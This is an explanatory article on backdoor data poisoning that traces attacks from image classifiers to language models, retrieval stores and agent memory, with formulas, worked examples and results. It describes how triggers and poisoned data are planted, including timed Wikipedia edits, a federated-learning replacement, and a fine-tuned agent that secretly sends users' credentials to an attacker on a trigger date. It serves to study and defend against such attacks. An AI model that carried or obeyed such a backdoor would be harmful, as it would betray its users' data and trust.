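# Backdoor data poisoning, from image classifiers to language-model agents with memory

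## How models learn, retrieve and remember

A backdoor attack leaves a machine-learning system working normally until a condition the attacker chose appears, and then the system does what the attacker wants. Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples or texts in data that the system learns from or consults. Poisoning is older than today's neural networks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), dates the first cases to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. Backdoor poisoning began with image classifiers and has since spread to language models, the document collections they consult, and the notes that software agents keep for themselves. Data enters each of these in a different way, and the attacks depend closely on how it does.

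### Fitting a classifier and checking it

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs of road signs into "stop" and "speed limit". *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early paper on backdoors in neural networks, describes a classifier in the standard way, as a function F that takes an input x (an image's pixel values as a list of numbers) and returns a probability for each class. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. A deep network computes F in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a table of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, Θ.

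Nobody writes the parameters by hand. A training algorithm looks for them with the help of S examples, each an input x_i with its correct label z_i, and tries to make the total error as small as possible:

Θ = the parameters that minimise Σ L(F(x_i), z_i), summed over i = 1, …, S

Here L, the loss, measures how far the network's prediction is from the label. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so the algorithm starts with some initial weights and adjusts them in many small steps that lower the loss. The examples and their labels are the only information in the formula about what the classes mean. Learning any pattern that reliably accompanies a label in the training set will lower the loss, whether or not anyone wanted the pattern there. If every sheep in the training photographs stands on grass, the trained network may well treat a grassy background as evidence of sheep.

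The user measures the trained model's accuracy on a validation set, which is a set of labelled examples kept back from training. Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends a network's design to an outside trainer and accepts the returned parameters only if accuracy on the validation set reaches a target a\*. The target might come from the user's knowledge of the field, a simpler model trained in-house, or a contract with the trainer. The trainer never has access to the validation set.

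Validation accuracy is a sound test of performance on inputs like those in the validation set, but it gives no information about other inputs because it is an average over the images in the set. Suppose a network misclassifies every sign that carries a certain sticker and otherwise matches a network trained on clean data. If a share p of the validation images show the sticker, the fault lowers accuracy by at most p. One such image in 10,000 lowers it by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs. If no image shows the sticker, the two networks get exactly the same score. Ten times as many validation images from the same source would not help if that source contains no stickers.

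Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so many users start with one that someone else has trained. They refine its weights on their own examples, or replace the last few layers and retrain only those. This is called fine-tuning, or transfer learning. It works because the early layers of an image network respond to edges and shapes that are useful for many tasks. Gu and colleagues, for example, adapted a network for American traffic signs to Swedish ones. The user then inherits most of the weights from a stranger. A supplier can also alter the weights of a trained network before passing it on, and *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2017) is an early study of such attacks.

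### Language models

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. In pre-training, the developer fits the weights on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. The next token in the text serves as the label, so nobody has to annotate the data. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights on a much smaller, higher-quality dataset. In the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which NIST gives as an example, the developer first trains the model on ideal replies. People then compare alternative replies, and the developer fits a second model to predict their preferences. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards replies that the second model rates highly. Outsiders can introduce data at every stage, through web pages in pre-training and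 as human contributors later on, and there is too much data for the developer to read it all. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters needs 11 trillion tokens of training text to make the best use of computing power.

After training, the weights stay fixed, but the model's behaviour still depends heavily on the prompt, the text it receives as input. If a prompt contains a few worked examples before the question, the model tends to continue in the same manner, an effect known as in-context learning. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a prompt as demonstrations d_1, …, d_K together with a query, where each demonstration consists of a question, some reasoning steps and an answer. The demonstrations play part of the role that training examples play for a classifier, but they do not change the weights, so their effect ends with the prompt.

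A language model receives everything in its prompt, including the developer's instructions, the user's question and any pasted documents, as one sequence of tokens. NIST attributes many security problems in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

### Embeddings and the search for the nearest text

Many systems search a large store of texts for relevant ones before they answer a question. The common method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. A separate network, the encoder, produces them. It is trained to place related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, close together and unrelated texts far apart. Unlike older search methods, which count shared words, embeddings can match a question to a passage that has almost no words in common with it.

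A frequent measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator, the inner product u · v, is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Dividing by the lengths |u| and |v| removes the effect of the lists' magnitudes, so only their directions count. The result lies between −1 and 1, where 1 means the same direction.

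Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, and a single entry seldom has a meaning a person could name, but three made-up entries are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question "When does the library open on Saturday?" has the embedding (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and the store holds three texts.

| Text in the store | Embedding | Inner product with the question | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
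| "The library opens at ten on Saturdays." | (4, 3, 0) | 24 | 0.96 |
| "The library lends films for a week." | (4, 0, 3) | 12 | 0.48 |
| "Bake the loaf for forty minutes." | (0, 5, 12) | 20 | 0.31 |

For the first text, the cosine similarity is (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. A system that fetches the two nearest entries by cosine similarity returns the two sentences about the library. If it ranks by inner product instead, it returns the sentence about the opening hours and the one about the loaf of bread, because the bread's embedding is longer (13 against 5) and the inner product does not correct for length. Systems use both measures, which give the same ranking when all embeddings have the same length.

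Someone now adds a fourth text, "On Saturdays the library is open from ten until four", with the embedding (5, 12, 0). Its inner product with the question is 63, and its cosine similarity is 63/65, or about 0.97. It ranks first under either measure and pushes one of the earlier results out of the top two, although the encoder and the other entries have not changed. A text's rank depends on the other texts it is compared with, and a system that always retrieves two texts will do so even when neither is relevant.

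Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) joins this kind of search to a language model: the system fetches the nearest texts and places them in the model's prompt. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, computed an embedding for each chunk, and ranked chunks by inner product with the question. The generator, a model with 400 million parameters, received the question and a retrieved chunk joined end to end. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

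p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the k chunks z at the top of the ranking

The factor p(z | x) grows exponentially with the chunk's inner product, so a chunk with a much larger inner product than the others largely determines the answer. Current systems often put all the retrieved texts into one prompt instead and let the model weigh them.

Lewis and colleagues distinguished such a system's "parametric" memory, which is what the generator's weights hold from training, from its "non-parametric" memory, which is the index of texts. They saw an advantage in the index because people can inspect it, extend it and replace it with a newer one without retraining the model. The weights still contribute to the answers. On one set of questions, the system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where none of the retrieved texts contained the answer.

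When an index is easy to extend, an attacker may be able to add harmful passages to it. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) call this corpus poisoning in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. They distinguish it from data poisoning because it leaves the training data and the retriever unchanged. NIST's definition of data poisoning also covers only training data. A broader usage of the term covers both kinds of attack, which has the advantage of including harmful text wherever it is stored.

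### Agents, sessions and memory

An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model's output selects an action, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and the model runs again until the task is finished. Most actions are tool calls. A tool is a software function, such as one that reads e-mail or changes a calendar, and a tool call is the model's request to run it with particular inputs.

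Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, give a compact notation. Session number t is one task from start to finish:

session t = (x_t, a_1, o_1, …, a_K, o_K, r_t)

An agent responds to the user's request x_t by taking K actions, each followed by an observation o (what the tool returned), and then giving a reply r_t. The agent chooses K. The observations contain content that the user did not write and may never see, such as the body of an e-mail, a web page or a shared file. In an indirect prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in such content and the agent follows them as if the user had given them.

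Each session in this scheme starts with an empty context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once. Anything the agent knows from earlier work must therefore come from a store outside the model. Du's survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) defines memory as the ability to keep, organise and selectively recall information across interactions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) separates short-term memory, which ends with the session, from long-term memory, which the agent writes in one session and reads in later ones.

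Yang and colleagues reduce the long-term kind to two operations. The memory M_0 is empty at the outset. Before session t the agent reads from the store as the previous session left it, and after session t it writes:

c_t = ρ(M_{t-1}, x_t)

M_t = U(M_{t-1}, session t)

The retrieval operation ρ selects the stored items that seem relevant to the request, and the retrieved text c_t goes into the prompt alongside the request. The update operation U turns the old memory and the record of the session into the new memory. Suppose that in session 1 a user asks for a restaurant booking and mentions that she does not eat fish. U may store a short note of this in M_1. In session 2 she asks for a dinner menu, ρ retrieves the note, and the resulting menu contains no fish, although her request did not mention it.

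Content that arrives during session t can affect sessions from t+1 onwards through memory, but only if U stores it. How long it stays depends on later updates, in which U may copy it, merge it with other items, reword it or drop it. U also processes the whole session. Yang and colleagues give the memory system a record of the request, the agent's messages, its tool calls, the observations and the reply, so a sentence from an e-mail is as much a candidate for storage as one from the user. They leave out the retrieved text c_t so that old memories are not copied back into the store after every session.

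Writing to memory and retrieving from it can be very simple. In the agents that Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) studied, memory is a list of pairs, each with a past request as its key and the solution as its value. The system embeds the new request, finds the K keys with the highest cosine similarity, and puts those pairs into the prompt as worked examples. The agent therefore uses its memory through retrieval and in-context learning alone. Newer systems do more processing. Some extract facts from a session and discard the rest, while others build linked notes or a graph of people, things and their relations. Dash and colleagues distinguish three kinds of memory content: facts about the user or the surroundings, records of past actions and their outcomes, and procedures that the agent can load and carry out again. The routes by which these are written to memory, called write channels, also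 differ.

An agent with memory changes with use even though its weights stay fixed. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes such an agent as a fixed-weight model plus an editable text memory that the agent maintains. Many designs rewrite the memory after every interaction, on the assumption that updates do no harm. The paper's experiments, which involved no attacker, contradict this assumption. Agents often benefited from individual past episodes but did not reliably turn them into lessons that held up over time. Memory also has no standard equivalent of a validation set. A user can test a classifier once before accepting it, but a memory changes after each session, and Dash and colleagues find that agent systems typically store whatever the model decides to write without checking it.

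### Where attackers have put the poison

The table lists the places in the order this section described them, except that the weights follow the training data. The papers are early but not always the first. For prompt examples, Xiang and colleagues credit a 2023 attack by Wang and colleagues as the first to need no access to the training set or the weights.

| Place | What the attacker changes | Early paper | Year |
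|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples or labels from which the weights are fitted | Gu and colleagues | 2017 |
| Weights | The parameters of a trained network | Liu and colleagues | 2017 |
| Prompt examples | Worked examples placed before the question | Xiang and colleagues | 2024 |
| Retrieval store | Texts that a system searches | Zhong and colleagues | 2023 |
| Agent memory | Entries that an agent reads in later sessions | Chen and colleagues | 2024 |

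## What makes an attack a backdoor

Poison in any of these places may only make a system worse, but a backdoor has to do something more specific. Gu and colleagues set out its requirements for the case where a user outsources training and checks the trained model against the target accuracy a\*.

### The two conditions

Let Θ\* stand for the parameters that an honest trainer would return and Θ′ for those that the attacker returns. The attacker also chooses a secret property P. For an input x that has the property, such as a road sign with a certain sticker on it, P(x) = 1, and for all other inputs P(x) = 0. The feature that makes P(x) equal 1 is the trigger. The attacker wants Θ′ to meet two conditions:

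Acceptance condition: accuracy of F with Θ′ on the validation set ≥ a\*

Trigger condition: for every x with P(x) = 1, the label from Θ′ is l(x), and l(x) differs from the label from Θ\*

The function l is the attacker's rule for choosing the label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular label, such as "speed limit" for every marked stop sign. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong label. The attacker may add training examples, change the settings of the training algorithm or write the parameters by hand, though later attacks succeeded with much less access.

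The attacker can change everything except the network's design, which the user specified. If the attacker could also change the design, it would be easy to build a second network that detects the trigger, run it beside the original, and add a final layer that overrides the original's output whenever the trigger appears. Instead, the attacker has to find weights that make the user's network behave normally on clean inputs and produce the attacker's chosen output when the trigger appears.

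Neither condition is much of a threat alone. A network that meets only the acceptance condition may be a good network. Gu and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues (2016), on networks that many users train together, as an example of an attack that ignores the acceptance condition. By poisoning 10% of the training data, an attacker could make the network misclassify a chosen class with a 99% success rate. But that class also appears in the validation set, so the user would notice the failure and discard the network.

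A network that meets both conditions passes the only test the user performs but fails on inputs outside that test. The user could expose it by comparing its answers with those of Θ\*, but a user who had Θ\* would not need the trainer. The user could also test for the trigger, but P is secret and there are too many candidates to try. In a 28 × 28 image, a user could check all 784 positions for a single bright pixel, but there are about 15.6 billion ways to place four.

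The words "for every x" set a standard that no experiment quite reaches, so researchers report a rate. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give the usual definition for a targeted attack:

attack success rate = the probability that F(T(x)) is the attacker's target label, for x drawn from the test set

Here T adds the trigger to an image. This formula leaves out the comparison with an honest network, which can inflate the result. If the test set has ten equally common classes, about a tenth of the images already belong to the target class, so an accurate honest network that ignores the trigger will score about 10%. Excluding those images removes most of this effect.

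### Handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues first tried the attack on MNIST, a standard dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A network they trained on clean data labelled 99.5% of the digits correctly. They used two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom right corner. That corner is dark in every clean image, so a validation set of ordinary digits contains no triggers.

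To plant the backdoor, they picked a random share of the training images, added marked copies with the labels they wanted, and trained the same network design on the enlarged set. In some runs they also had to adjust training settings such as the step size.

BadNets tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 ways to turn one digit into a different one. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data, and in some cases it was slightly lower. On digits with the added pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

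In another version, the trigger raised the answer by one, so that a marked 3 became a 4. This requires the network to recognise the digit as well as the trigger, so it cannot give the same answer for every marked image. The backdoored network still gave the attacker's label for more than 99% of marked images, and its average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the network trained without poisoned data. Some filters in its first layer (small grids of weights that respond to local patterns) had come to detect the trigger specifically.

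### Traffic signs

The next experiment used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs and a network that finds the signs in a picture and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note relative to the sign. The attacker wanted the network to label stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs.

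| Network | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

All three attacks succeeded on more than 90% of marked stop signs. *BadNets* states in its introduction that they reduced accuracy on clean images by less than 1%. This is true of the yellow square and the flower, but the bomb reduced it by 2.9 points. The loss on clean speed-limit signs was larger than the average loss, reaching 12 points for the bomb. A user who set a separate accuracy target for each class might have rejected the network with the bomb backdoor.

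In an untargeted version of the attack with the yellow square, the backdoored network correctly labelled only 1.3% of marked signs but 86.4% of clean ones. A network without the backdoor correctly labelled 82.0% of marked signs and 90.0% of clean ones, so the square itself accounts for a small part of the drop in accuracy on marked signs and the backdoor for the rest.

Gu and colleagues had pasted these triggers into the images digitally. To test a physical one, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a digital trigger can carry over to a real object, but one photograph can't establish how often the attack works at different distances, at different angles or in different light. According to Abbasi and colleagues, later studies with sunglasses, stickers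 and T-shirts found that physical triggers often work well but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

### The transfer to Swedish signs

The last experiment tested whether a backdoor survives when a user adapts the network to a new task. The user downloaded the backdoored American network, kept its early, convolutional layers and retrained the later ones from scratch on clean Swedish signs in five categories. The attack was untargeted, so it succeeded if the retrained network had low accuracy on marked signs and normal accuracy on clean ones.

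The abstract of *BadNets* reports an average drop in accuracy of 25% when the trigger is present, but this figure comes from a strengthened version of the attack. Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the American network that became active only when the trigger was present. Before passing the network on, the attacker multiplied the input weights of these neurons by a factor k, which increased their response to the trigger.

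| Source of the Swedish network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on marked signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored network, plain (k = 1) | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored network, k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored network, k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The plain backdoor lowered accuracy on marked signs to 61.6%, and the stronger version, with k = 20, lowered it to 45.1%. These are 8.6 and 25.1 points below the honest network. The stronger version was also easier to notice because it lost accuracy on clean signs. Gu and colleagues report this loss as 3%, but their figures show a drop of 4.4 points from the honest network and 6.6 from the plain backdoor. The plain backdoor had a higher average accuracy on clean signs than the honest network, so it would pass any test of average accuracy that the honest network passed. However, it did worse in two of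 the five categories, scoring 85.8% against 89.7% on prohibitory signs and 63.5% against 68.1% on warning signs, so a separate accuracy target for each category might have exposed it.

A backdoor can therefore survive retraining of the later layers, though in a weaker form than the abstract implies. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect with their attack. After transfer learning, their altered network classified about 76% of normal inputs and 56% of inputs with the trigger correctly, while an unaltered network was about equally accurate on both.

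To see how an attacker might get such a network to users, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained networks. A user can check a download by computing its checksum, a short string that changes if the file changes, and comparing it with the published one. Of the 39 models listed, 22 had no published checksum. For another, well-known model, the two checksums did not match. That model had 49 stars and 24 comments, but no comment mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that the model's author had forgotten to update the checksum, so this is evidence of careless checking rather than of an attack.

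### Earlier hidden rules and poisoned learners

The idea of hiding a rule in software that passes inspection is much older than *BadNets*. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a rigged version of a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. When it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it added both this password rule and the rule for copying itself to the new compiler. A programmer could therefore read the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong. Neural networks are even harder to inspect by reading, since their behaviour comes from large tables of numbers.

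The first attacks on learning systems targeted spam filters. A Bayesian spam filter uses the words in earlier messages to estimate how likely a new message is to be spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two attacks on this kind of filter, both of which the article's author had presented in 2004. One failed, and the other was effective but impractical. Software makers still disagreed in 2006 about whether poisoning worked, and those who believed it did were companies with non-Bayesian filters, while the makers of Bayesian filters did not.

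In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. They could also keep particular e-mails from reaching a victim. In *Misleading learners* (2009), the same researchers added an attack that got spam into the victim's inbox.

Attackers could also exploit software that learned to recognise computer worms. One such system, Polygraph, collected samples of a worm, found the byte strings common to all of them, and blocked any traffic that contained the full set. Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph* (2006), showed how a worm's author could exploit this rule. The author puts, say, 400 meaningless strings into every copy of the worm, and Polygraph learns to require all 400. The author then releases copies with one string missing, which get through until Polygraph captures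 one and updates its rule. The author can then drop another string and repeat the process.

Newsome and colleagues simulated a worm spreading among a million vulnerable machines, generously assuming that every update reached all defenders instantly. Without the trick, the worm infected 4,990 machines before the defence stopped it, but the trick increased the number of infected machines to 330,000.

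This comes close to meeting both of Gu and colleagues' conditions. Polygraph's rule correctly handles all the worm samples collected so far but fails on inputs with a property the attacker chose. The trigger is the absence of a string. The poisoned samples are also correctly labelled, since they are all worms. However, the failure lasts only until the next update, whereas a classifier with fixed weights keeps its backdoor.

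The worm's author can also dispense with feedback from the defence. In a randomised version, each copy contains each of α meaningless strings with probability p. After s samples, about α·p^s strings have appeared in every sample and entered the rule. A new copy contains all of them with probability p^(α·p^s), so the share of copies that escape is

F(s) = 1 − p^(α·p^s)

With α = 400 and p = 0.995, about half of all copies still escape after 200 samples. In the simulation, a version with p = 0.999 infected 305,000 machines. This attack has no trigger like a backdoor's, because copies get through at random.

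Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, tricked such systems into blocking legitimate traffic. An obvious remedy was to test each new blocking rule on stored normal traffic before using it. Chung and Mok (2007) then devised two attacks that this check could not stop if the normal traffic had certain common characteristics. Their work anticipated the acceptance condition, since the malicious rule had to pass a test on ordinary data.

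*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes causative attacks, which manipulate training data, from exploratory attacks, which exploit a trained classifier. Poisoning is a causative attack that uses specially crafted training points. A backdoor planted through poisoning involves both kinds of attack, because the attacker manipulates the training data and later uses a trigger to exploit the trained model.

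Geigel (2013) combined a trigger with a neural network four years before *BadNets*. He trained a network on a compromised dataset so that its weights held a malicious program alongside the data for its intended task. One specific input caused modified code around the network to interpret the malicious data as a program.

### How new BadNets was

Gu and colleagues call the security risks new, but they do not claim to have made the first neural network with a backdoor, which Geigel's earlier paper would have contradicted. They cite neither Geigel nor Thompson, and they name Shen and colleagues' attack as the closest to their own. Later accounts have partly restored the connection to this earlier work. For example, *A survey of backdoor attacks and defences* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea from traditional software backdoors to neural networks and cites both Geigel and *BadNets*.

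But Geigel's attack needs modified code to turn the weights into a program, so a user who ran the same weights with clean software would presumably be safe. In *BadNets*, the software and the network's design are ordinary and the harm is a wrong answer from the network itself, so inspecting the surrounding code would find nothing. Gu and colleagues also required the attack to pass the user's accuracy test, and showed that one simple method of poisoning worked on both digits and road signs. The claim to novelty holds for this combination, though the hidden trigger, the poisoned training set and the defeated check all had precedents.

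### Where a backdoor ends and other attacks begin

The documentation of TrojAI, a software package for research on these attacks, distinguishes backdoors by their specificity from the broader category of data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates training data to make a system ineffective. The spam filter that Nelson and colleagues made useless is a clear case of indiscriminate poisoning, because it fails on ordinary mail and its owner will soon notice.

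The Swedish network with k = 100 is harder to classify. Its accuracy is 13.3 points below the honest network's on clean signs and 39.4 points below it on marked ones, so it shows both general damage and a strong response to the trigger. Whether it meets the acceptance condition, and so works as a backdoor, depends on the accuracy the user requires. A user who requires 70% will reject both this network and the one with k = 20. A user who sets the target at the 55% their own simple model reaches will accept it.

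An attacker may instead want the system to fail on one fixed input, such as a particular person's photograph, without adding anything to it. Ordinary accuracy can stay high here too, so the acceptance condition does not separate this attack from a backdoor. The usual difference is that a backdoor's trigger is reusable, so the attacker can apply the operation T in the attack success rate to any image, including images created after the training data was poisoned.

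Nelson and colleagues' attack on particular e-mails is a borderline case. Formally, the trigger condition allows P(x) to be 1 for a single message, which would make the attack a backdoor. In practice the filter classifies messages by their words, so poison against one message will probably affect others with similar wording, and P(x) would then be 1 for a small group of messages. But the attacker has no trigger to add to an arbitrary message, and the victim's correspondent writes the message that the filter blocks. On the usual understanding, this is targeted poisoning. Requiring the attacker to control the trigger would be too strict, however, because TrojAI's definition also allows triggers that occur naturally, provided that they are present only when the attacker wants the hidden behaviour.

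Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes, often too small for people to see, that cause a classifier to make a mistake. They can look very much like inputs with a trigger, and some of the changes work on many images and several networks, so reusability does not distinguish them from triggers. An adversarial example exploits a weakness that arose in honest training, while a backdoor is a weakness that somebody put there. The trigger condition therefore requires an answer that an honest network would not give. The yellow square meets this condition, since the honest network classified 82.0% of marked signs correctly and the backdoored one 1.3%.

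Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if researchers solved adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of their inputs and respond to them. Liu and colleagues tested two defences against adversarial examples and found mixed support for this view. When they reduced the colours in an image to 3 bits per channel, their network's clean accuracy fell from 71.75% to 69.4%, but the attack success rate (the share of marked faces from the original data that the network identified as the attacker's chosen person) rose from 83.65% to 86.4%. Smoothing the image over a small window reduced the success rate from 86.2% to 75.5%, even though the attacker had prepared the network for blurred images.

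AnyDoor, a 2024 attack by Lu and colleagues on models that take both images and text, is the hard case for this boundary. The attacker adds a universal change to images when the model is in use, and this triggers the behaviour the attacker wants. Abbasi and colleagues include it in their survey as a backdoor injected at test time, although the attacker needs no access to training. It cannot be a backdoor by Gu and colleagues' definition, because the attacker doesn't change the parameters, so Θ′ and Θ\* are identical and cannot give different answers to the same input. The same objection applies to prompt injection, which also works on an unmodified model.

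AdvTrojan, which Abbasi and colleagues also discuss, requires both a poisoned model and a crafted change to the input. It counts as a backdoor under the trigger condition if the same change would not have worked on an unpoisoned model.

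## What the attacker must control, and how much poison it takes

In *BadNets*, the attacker controlled the whole training process. Later researchers asked how much of that control an attacker could do without, and how little poisoned data would still plant a backdoor. They describe each case with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

### Control of training or of the finished model

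Anyone who trains a model and publishes it for others to download has as much control as the trainer in *BadNets*. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) took this role and fine-tuned two open language models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 9,000 software-engineering conversations, each in two copies. One copy was ordinary, while the other contained a date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. The resulting agents made the malicious call in at least 99.6% of test conversations with the trigger date and at most 0.6% of those without it.

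An attacker can also start from a model that someone else has trained, without having the training data, as Liu and colleagues showed in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. Retraining the network on marked images alone would ruin its ordinary accuracy, so the attacker first has to replace the missing data. For each class, the attacker adjusts the pixels of an arbitrary image until the network assigns it to that class with high confidence. These artificial images may look nothing like photographs, but including them in the retraining is enough to preserve the network's accuracy on ordinary images.

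The attacker also adapts the trigger to the network by choosing an area of the image and a few neurons, then adjusting the pixels in that area until the neurons respond strongly. The attacker then retrains the later layers on the artificial images, giving those with the trigger the attacker's label and those without it their ordinary label.

### A few added examples

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. This attacker can add a small number of training examples, but can't touch the training process and knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set. They attacked a face-recognition system that decides who may log in. The attacker adds, for instance, pictures of people wearing a particular pair of glasses, labelled as an authorised user. Anyone who later puts on the glasses may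 then pass as that user. About 50 added pictures were enough to make the system identify more than 90% of marked faces as the authorised user.

The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, because any model that fits its training data well will also fit the added pictures. The glasses are the only feature that all the added pictures share and the other pictures lack. But the labels are wrong, so someone looking through the training set might notice several strangers under one user's name.

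### Poison with correct labels

A clean-label attack avoids this problem, since every poisoned example carries a label that looks correct. The obvious way to do this is to put the trigger on ordinary pictures of the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that this works poorly. A network can already recognise a clear photograph of a speed-limit sign by its shape and digits, so learning the sticker in the corner would hardly lower the loss. Their solution was to make the ordinary features less useful:

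1. The attacker takes correctly labelled images of the target class.
2. The attacker changes each image slightly so that a network finds it hard to classify, though a person still recognises it. One method computes an adversarial change on a substitute network. Another uses an image generator to blend the picture part of the way towards a different class.
3. The attacker adds the trigger and leaves the label alone.
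4. The victim trains on the images. The trigger is now the easiest feature with which to explain their labels, so the network learns to associate it with the target class.
5. The attacker puts the trigger on an image of another class, and the network assigns it to the target class.

The trigger is still visible in the training images. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) removed it in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*. Let t be an ordinary image of the target class and s an image of another class with the trigger pasted onto it. The function f returns the features of an image, meaning the outputs of one of the network's inner layers. The attacker looks for a poisoned image z that solves

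minimise |f(z) − f(s)|², with every pixel of z within ε of the same pixel in t

With a small ε, z looks like t to a person, so t's label seems right, but the network computes almost the same features for z as for the marked image s. When the victim trains on z, the boundary between the classes moves until features like those of s fall on the target side. The network then classifies an image with the trigger as the target class, even though no training image contained the trigger.

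This requires the attacker to know f, so the method suits a victim who uses transfer learning and leaves a public network's early layers unchanged. Chen, Liu and colleagues' attacker needed wrong labels but no knowledge of the model, while Saha and colleagues' attacker can use correct labels but has to know the model. Threat models can't always be ranked from strong to weak, because an attacker who gives up one power may need another.

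### One participant in shared training

In federated learning, many participants train a model together without sharing their data. A server sends the current model to some of them, each trains it further on private data, and the server averages the changes. If G is the current model, m participants take part in a round, and L_i is the model that participant i sends back, then the simplest form of the new model is

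G_new = G + (1/m) · Σ (L_i − G), summed over the m participants

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* that one participant can take over this average. Suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model X and wants the server to adopt it. The attacker sends

L = G + m · (X − G)

In federated learning, the server averages the changes that m participants make to the shared model G. An attacker who wants to replace G with a backdoored model X submits the change X − G multiplied by m, so with 100 participants the attacker multiplies it by 100. Averaging divides by m, which leaves the attacker's contribution at exactly X − G. Late in training, the honest changes are small and partly cancel each other out, so the new shared model, G_new, is close to X.

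The attacker here controls one participant's weights as well as its data, and so has more control than an attacker who can only add examples. A server could reject unusually large changes to the weights, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues described ways to train the malicious model so that its changes stay within the server's limit.

### Pages that a crawler will collect

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks on web training data that both depend on when a dataset's builders look at a page.

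The makers of large image datasets often publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images, and each developer downloads the images later, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired. An attacker can buy one and place new images at the old addresses, and developers will download them under the original captions. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets, for $60. Developers could detect the switch by checking each image against a checksum, but they would also reject images that a website had merely resized.

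Their other attack targets Wikipedia, whose volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly. Dataset builders use copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes at regular intervals. An attacker who can predict when an article will be copied can edit it just before, and the bad text stays in the copy even if a volunteer removes it from the site minutes later. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way, which would be about 0.27% of the training collection Dolma. These figures imply that Wikipedia makes up about 4% of Dolma. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents in the newer Dolma 3, so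 the same edits would probably be a much smaller share of that collection.

### Share and count

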